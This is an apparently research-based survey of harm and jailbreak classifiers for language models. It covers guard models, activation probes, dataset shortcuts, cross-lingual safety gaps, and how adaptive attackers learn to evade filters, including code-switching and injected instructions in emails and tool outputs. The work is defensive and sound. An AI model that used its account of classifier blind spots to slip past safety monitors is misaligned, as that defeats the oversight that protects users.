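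Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, and attackers can do the same to get past a filter. On a benchmark of such attacks, the two versions of CREST scored 93.2 and 92.5, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 53.1 for DuoGuard. A shared representation should help here because the classifier doesn't have to decide which language it is reading. But the benchmark is built from attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier flags ordinary bilingual conversation, where a harmless word in one language may resemble an insult in the other.

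### Why language models' safeguards vary by language

A language model may itself refuse a harmful request, which adds a safeguard beyond the guard model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied language models' responses to harmful requests rather than classifiers. They gave 315 MultiJail prompts in each of ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models, ten times each. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe.

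A raw failure rate mixes several causes. Zhang and colleagues separated them with item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Their formula is

probability of a safe response = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|
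| θ | How safely the model responds in English |
| δ | How much this model's safety changes in another language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes prompts in general |
| τ | How much harder the language makes this particular prompt |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

For example, let α be 1, θ be 2, β be −1 and δ be 0. The model then responds safely to the English prompt 95% of the time. If γ is 0.5 in Swahili, the rate falls to 92%. If, in addition, τ is 2 because the translated prompt works unusually well as an attack, the rate falls to 62%.

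The data can separate these causes because every model answers every prompt in every language. The formula attributes one model failing more often in Swahili to δ, and most models failing more often on a single Swahili prompt to τ. An overall increase in difficulty could still count as either γ or a rise in every τ, so the researchers chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages and kept their τ close to zero. They also assumed most other τ were small.

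Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, contrary to the usual expectation. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe responses 22% of the time in English and 12% in Bengali. The cause is unknown, but misunderstanding explains little of it, since an audit found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. Many GPT models failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

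Prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least data. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the chosen 40 had a τ larger than the language's overall effect, compared with 17% to 27% in most other languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though it mattered in a few extreme cases, such as one where "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

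These findings don't carry over directly to harm classifiers. A language model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a useless answer, which counts as safe, but a classifier that misunderstands it may let it through. The study also measured only one kind of error. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, yet a refusal still counted as a safe response. Researchers could apply the same formula to guard models and use τ to identify prompts that violate translation invariance, but they would need harmless prompts as well, because otherwise a classifier that flagged everything would look perfect.

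### Languages as training environments

Direct tests of IRM on harm classifiers with languages as the environments are hard to find, although languages seem a natural choice. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) adapts IRM to language models by treating the main body of the network as Φ and its output layers as *w*. This shows how to apply IRM to a large text model, but not whether languages make useful environments. The closest test on a harm classifier is by Adragna and colleagues, whose environments differed only in how closely mentions of a group correlated with toxicity. A change of language also alters vocabulary, topics and often labelling rules.

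Theory suggests that the choice of data matters a great deal. Suppose a developer translates one English dataset into 13 languages and treats each language as an environment. If mentions of a minority predict harm in 60% of the English examples, they also do so in 60% of every translation. IRM would keep this feature because its relationship to harm is the same in every environment. It could discard only cues that vary with the language or the translator, such as spelling or awkward phrasing.

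Datasets collected separately in each language would reveal a larger number of unstable features, but they would also differ in their policies and base rates. IRM might then discard a useful feature because annotators disagreed about it, as it might with datasets from two platforms. The encoder could also satisfy IRM's condition while keeping unstable features, by representing each language in its own region of the feature space.

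A fair test would use texts written by local speakers of many languages and labelled under one policy, and would leave whole languages out of training. The comparison should include ERM with the same encoder and a few dozen labels from the new language, since 25 tweets recovered much of the lost performance in Nozza's Italian test.

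## Classifiers of harmful prompts to language models

Developers usually train classifiers of harmful prompts on a pool of many datasets, so the datasets are the natural choice of environments. This pooling creates a shortcut, because the dataset a prompt came from often reveals its label.

### How guard models and probes read a prompt

A guard model is usually a language model fine-tuned to read a prompt and write a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category of harm. The probability the guard model gives to "unsafe" can serve as the score. It needs only the text, so it can screen prompts for any language model, including one whose internals the developer can't see. The drawback is that every prompt has to pass through two models.

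A probe avoids most of that cost. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers, which the model computes anyway. Fomin worked mainly with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and took the 4,096 numbers that its last layer produces at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression turned them into a score:

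probability that the prompt is malicious = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆ + *b*)

The *h* values are the activations. Training leaves the language model unchanged and sets only *b* and the *w* values, which determine how much weight each activation gets.

### Why pooled datasets invite shortcuts

Prompt datasets seldom contain many attacks and many ordinary prompts together. In Fomin's collection, for example, AdvBench consists of 520 harmful requests and Dolly of 10,000 harmless instructions. The eleven datasets with only one label supply 61% of the collection's 105,000 prompts, and another 16% come from two datasets that are more than 90% malicious. A classifier that could recognise only which dataset a prompt came from would therefore be right about 90% of the time if it gave each prompt its dataset's more common label.

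Two email datasets illustrate the danger. LLMail consists of 9,998 emails that contain injected instructions, all labelled malicious, and the other consists of 10,000 ordinary emails from the company Enron, all labelled harmless. Small differences in format are enough to tell the two apart when both are in the training data. When Enron is left out, most of the remaining emails are probably malicious, so looking like an email becomes a sign of an attack. The probe trained without Enron flagged 17% of the Enron emails, compared with less than 1% when it had trained on other Enron emails.

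### Results with whole datasets left out

Fomin used four language models to compare random splits with leaving out one dataset at a time. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank malicious prompts above harmless ones.

| Language model | Random splits | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
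| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Some of the gap may come from pooling scores to compute the AUROC. Each dataset is left out in turn and scored by a different probe. If one probe gives generally lower scores than another, the pooled ranking is worse even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. The best threshold did vary widely, from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. But operators face this problem too, because they have to choose a threshold before seeing labels from the new source.

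The drop was also very uneven. The next table gives the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B probe on the six datasets that have an official test set.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Same dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
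| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The datasets on which the probe did poorly would have been hard to predict. It caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, a similar collection. On InjecAgent, where the attack is hidden in the output of a software tool, recall was 99% with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Qwen-3.5-2B.

Even these results may overstate recall on a new kind of request, because related datasets remain in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, recall on the pair fell from 71% to 45%.

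Probes still compare fairly well with guard models. Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the false-positive rate of each of two Meta guard models on harmless datasets. The table gives recall.

| Type of attack | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, same rate (3.0%) | PromptGuard 2 | Probe, same rate (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
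| Instructions hidden in other material | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Attempts to extract a secret | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100.0% | 11.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 3%, the probe did better than Llama Guard on everything except direct harmful requests. The probe had an AUROC of 0.912, but at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which is closer to what a busy service could tolerate, it missed more than half of the attacks of every type.

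### Finding the source in the activations

Fomin trained a second classifier to predict from a model's activations which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, that people can often interpret. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

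This result shows that the information is available, but the harm classifier might not use it. Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of feature *j* after training on everything, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight after training without dataset *i*. The feature's retention is

*r*ⱼ = the smallest value of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ over all datasets *i*.

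If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in full training, 0.4 without Enron, and at least 1.8 when any other single dataset is left out, its retention is 0.2. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 were on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On Llama, the share ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

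Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have passed a simple check for association with malicious prompts. But their usefulness depended on which datasets happened to be included.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, though. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a language model reveal a password. A feature that detects requests for a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though it's a valid sign of that attack. The measure can't distinguish such a feature from one that detects Mosscap's formatting.

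Removing all 14 features lowered the average AUROC on the mixed-label datasets by only 0.1 points, evidently because other features carried the same information. Fomin treats retention as a diagnostic and doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven corrections

Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on datasets left out of training.

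| Correction | Change in points |
|---|---|
| DANN, which trains the features to hide their source | +0.4 |
| Removing the directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing types of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

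These are changes in accuracy and the 8.4-point gap is in AUROC, so one can't be subtracted from the other. But the Llama probe's accuracy averaged 81.8% with datasets left out and was above 94% on five of the six official test sets. A gain of less than one point is very small compared with that difference.

Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive. DANN in particular was erratic, and Fomin found no settings for it that both improved average accuracy and gave stable results across training runs, though such settings may exist.

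The theory covered earlier suggests that DANN was a poor match for these data, because DANN is designed to give features the same distribution across datasets. If features had the same distribution in a wholly malicious dataset and a wholly harmless one, any classifier's error rates on the two would add up to at least 100%. DANN can therefore succeed here only if the feature distributions remain somewhat different.

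IRM was not among the seven, and single-label datasets would pose the same problem for it as the single-label groups in CivilComments-WILDS. A developer could merge datasets until every environment contained both labels, such as by combining LLMail and Enron into an email environment. Nobody appears to have tested IRM this way on malicious prompts, and the result would depend on how the datasets were grouped.

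### Why hiding the source also hid evidence of harm

The projection that lowered accuracy by 1.75 points is the most informative of the seven. A prompt's activations can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Fomin found the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets and removed each prompt's position along them, leaving the other 4,080 dimensions unchanged. If information about source and harm lay in separate directions, this should have preserved the evidence of harm, and accuracy on new datasets should have stayed the same or risen.

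Removing 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by an average of 0.02 points over ten attempts, so the loss came from those particular directions. They also accounted for 9.2% of the harm probe's weight, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Both results suggest that some of the activations that identify the source also help identify harm.

The average hides large effects in both directions, as accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Evidently, source information had been lowering the probe's accuracy on LLMail, while on InjecAgent either it or something mixed up with it had been helping.

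Fomin calls the results consistent with overlap but not proof that source and harm are causally entangled. Part of the overlap also has a simpler explanation. AdvBench and Dolly differ mainly in that AdvBench contains harmful requests, so a classifier trained to tell them apart will use harm as a clue. Removing the directions it relies on then removes evidence of harm, even if the model represents formatting and harm separately. A cleaner experiment would look for source-identifying directions among malicious prompts only, and then among harmless prompts only, so that the directions couldn't separate the datasets by their harm labels.

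### Harmless twins for harmful prompts

A developer can add examples that make a shortcut less useful, rather than remove information. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by the company Astroware AI on its guard models, describes doing this with pairs of synthetic prompts. For each of many narrow kinds of harmful request, a language model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. For instance, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators establish the cause of a fire.

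The training collection contains about 441,000 harmful prompts, 603,000 harmless prompts on similar topics and 216,000 harmless everyday prompts. A sensitive topic still predicts harm in these data, because 42% of the prompts on such topics are harmful and none of the everyday ones are. The topic alone doesn't determine the label, but the classifier can combine it with other words, which it couldn't do if the developer had erased the topic from its features.

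*HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks of harmful prompts for its smaller model, which has 0.8 billion parameters. This model flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. According to the paper, it beats every other open guard model in the comparison, including some with 27 billion parameters. The larger version, with 4 billion, reaches an F1 of 92.0 and flags 3.5% of harmless prompts.

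However, the developers kept only the evaluation portions of the benchmarks out of training. They modeled the style of their synthetic prompts on the training portions of benchmark datasets, so these benchmarks are not new sources. The test is more like Fomin's official test sets, where the probe scored 0.997, than like a test on a dataset left out of training. The pairs are a sensible way to reduce false positives on sensitive topics, but the averages don't show how much the pairs help on an unfamiliar source.

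### One case in several forms

HaloGuard's pairs keep the wording similar and change the label, whereas *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the case and its label the same and changes the form. For example, a plan to leak private data could appear in a user's request, a model's answer, a long conversation, or the log of an AI agent that calls a software tool. Guard models trained on one of these forms often fail on the others.

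The researchers took 1,000 cases from four public datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, logs of a single agent and logs of several agents, in addition to the original prompts and responses. They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a small guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, using three losses:

- The ordinary loss rewards the right label for each text.
- A contrastive loss pulls together the representations of different forms of the same case, and pushes apart those of different cases.
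- A calibration loss penalises the model when its confidence in one form doesn't match how reliably it labels the other forms. Overconfidence costs more than underconfidence.

The tests used agent logs in an unfamiliar format (ATBench) and cases the model had to judge by a policy supplied with the text (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
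|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before fine-tuning | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the same cases with the ordinary loss | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard, all three losses | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG, a specialist in agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, a specialist in policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |

UniGuard gained 45 points on average, about 32 from fine-tuning on varied examples and the other 13 from the additional losses. Its performance on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed when it learned to ignore the form of a case. Form is a good candidate for a feature to discard because it is a weak predictor of whether a case is harmful.

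Calibration improved even more. The average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 43 to 8 percentage points, which matters if an operator sends uncertain cases to human reviewers.

The absolute scores are less impressive, since a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 when half the test cases are unsafe. Specialist classifiers also remained better on their own kind of test. Pham and colleagues say that they tested transfer to new forms and that they don't claim robustness to new kinds of harm.

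### Specialists behind a router

Pooled datasets often define harm differently, which makes it hard to tell a failure of the classifier from a difference in policy. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, reduced this problem by building GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 examples from nine datasets relabelled under one set of 15 categories. They accepted a label if three language models agreed on it and gave the remaining 12,327 examples to human annotators.

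The RouteGuard classifier uses a router that either passes each text as safe or sends it to one or more of five small guard models, which specialise in agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The idea is that these areas need different decision rules, and that a single model compromises between them.

The researchers held out two entire datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and trained on the other seven. All the models in the table had the same training data.

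| Model | Accuracy, familiar datasets | F1, familiar datasets | Accuracy, held-out datasets | F1, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.0% | 91.3 | 81.5% | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2% | 90.5 | 84.8% | 66.1 |
| RouteGuard 8B | 89.2% | 91.5 | 87.1% | 66.3 |

RouteGuard had the best accuracy on the held-out datasets, but its F1 was only 0.2 points above that of a single fine-tuned Llama Guard. Its lead was clearer in naming the type of harm, with an F1 of 53.0 compared with Llama Guard's 46.4. The two single models did about equally well on familiar data but differed widely on the held-out data, which suggests that the choice of starting model matters as much as the router.

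RouteGuard's F1 fell from about 91 on the familiar test examples to about 66 on the held-out ones, partly because a smaller share of the held-out examples were unsafe. Its accuracy and F1 imply that this share was between 58% and 69% for the familiar examples and between 13% and 26% for the held-out ones. That difference would have lowered F1 even if RouteGuard's error rates had stayed the same.

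The design can be extended to new threats. Mo and colleagues added specialists one at a time, leaving the old ones unchanged and retraining only the router on a fifth of the data. This preserved performance on older categories better than repeatedly fine-tuning one model. But it requires labelled examples of each new threat, so it helps the system adapt quickly without helping it generalise in advance.

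### Gains that leave the gap in place

Two other methods from 2026 help show what better transfer would look like. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard model to write the best case for a prompt being safe, then the best case for it being unsafe, and then decide between them. They trained a separate version on each of three datasets and tested each one on the other two.

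Compared with training the same model to give only the final answer, the method raised F1, averaged over the three versions, from 84.4 to 86.0 on the training dataset and from 75.3 to 76.8 on the other datasets. The two gains were about equal, so the classifier improved but was no more stable across datasets, and its F1 was still roughly nine points lower on the unfamiliar ones.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, compared a logistic regression with a clustering method, both using the same fine-tuned representation. The clustering method grouped the training examples into clusters and labelled each new text harmful or harmless according to its nearest cluster. They trained on one of four datasets at a time and tested on the other three, which gave 12 transfers.

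| | Logistic regression | Nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, same dataset | 9% | 9% |
| False-positive rate, other datasets | 47% | 33% |
| Miss rate, same dataset | 8% | 11% |
| Miss rate, other datasets | 17% | 26% |

The nearest-cluster method was 1.6 points more accurate on other datasets, but its average AUROC was only about half a point higher. Most of its accuracy advantage therefore seems to come from a different balance between false positives and misses, which an operator could also get by moving the threshold. Even the nearest-cluster method flagged about a third of harmless texts from unfamiliar datasets, far more than a live service could accept.

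### People who adapt to the classifier

All these tests use prompts written before the classifier existed. In deployment, people see which requests the system refuses, and some change what they write. Later prompts therefore depend partly on the classifier, and comparisons of past datasets cannot include that effect.

A feature may have been stable in every past dataset simply because nobody had a reason to change it. Stability across datasets doesn't measure how hard the feature is to change without giving up the harmful goal, which is what matters against someone who adapts. Harmful intent causally precedes the text, and *P*(Φ | *Y*) stays constant only while people with that intent keep writing the same way.

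A classifier's performance can fall even if nobody invents a new kind of harmful prompt. Suppose a classifier catches 950 of every 1,000 harmful prompts on every platform in its training data, and the 50 it misses all belong to one unusual kind. People give up on requests that fail, but repeat the ones that succeed and tell others about them. If the unusual kind grows to half of all harmful prompts, recall falls from 95% to 50%, although the classifier treats each kind of prompt as before. If the total number of prompts and the number of harmful ones stay the same, ten times as many of the prompts it passes are harmful, so a low score no longer indicates the same probability of harm as it did in every earlier environment.

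Relying on fewer features can make this worse. In the earlier example with two scores, a classifier using both the invariant score *C* and the unstable score *S* caught 57% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, while one using only *C* caught 20%. If people learn to write harmful texts that look harmless on *C*, the *C*-only classifier catches 1% of them, no better than chance, and the classifier using both scores still catches 23%. If they learn to defeat *S* instead, the *C*-only classifier catches 20% and the one using both catches 8%. Which classifier is safer depends on which score is easier to change, and a developer who chose *C* for its stability may not know which one that is.

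Results on adaptive attacks support this concern. Fomin cites 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues used such attacks to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Fomin considers adaptive attacks a complement to testing on left-out datasets, and warns that a small drop in performance on those datasets doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. Developers also need to continue adversarial testing after launch, because attackers will keep learning from the classifier's decisions.
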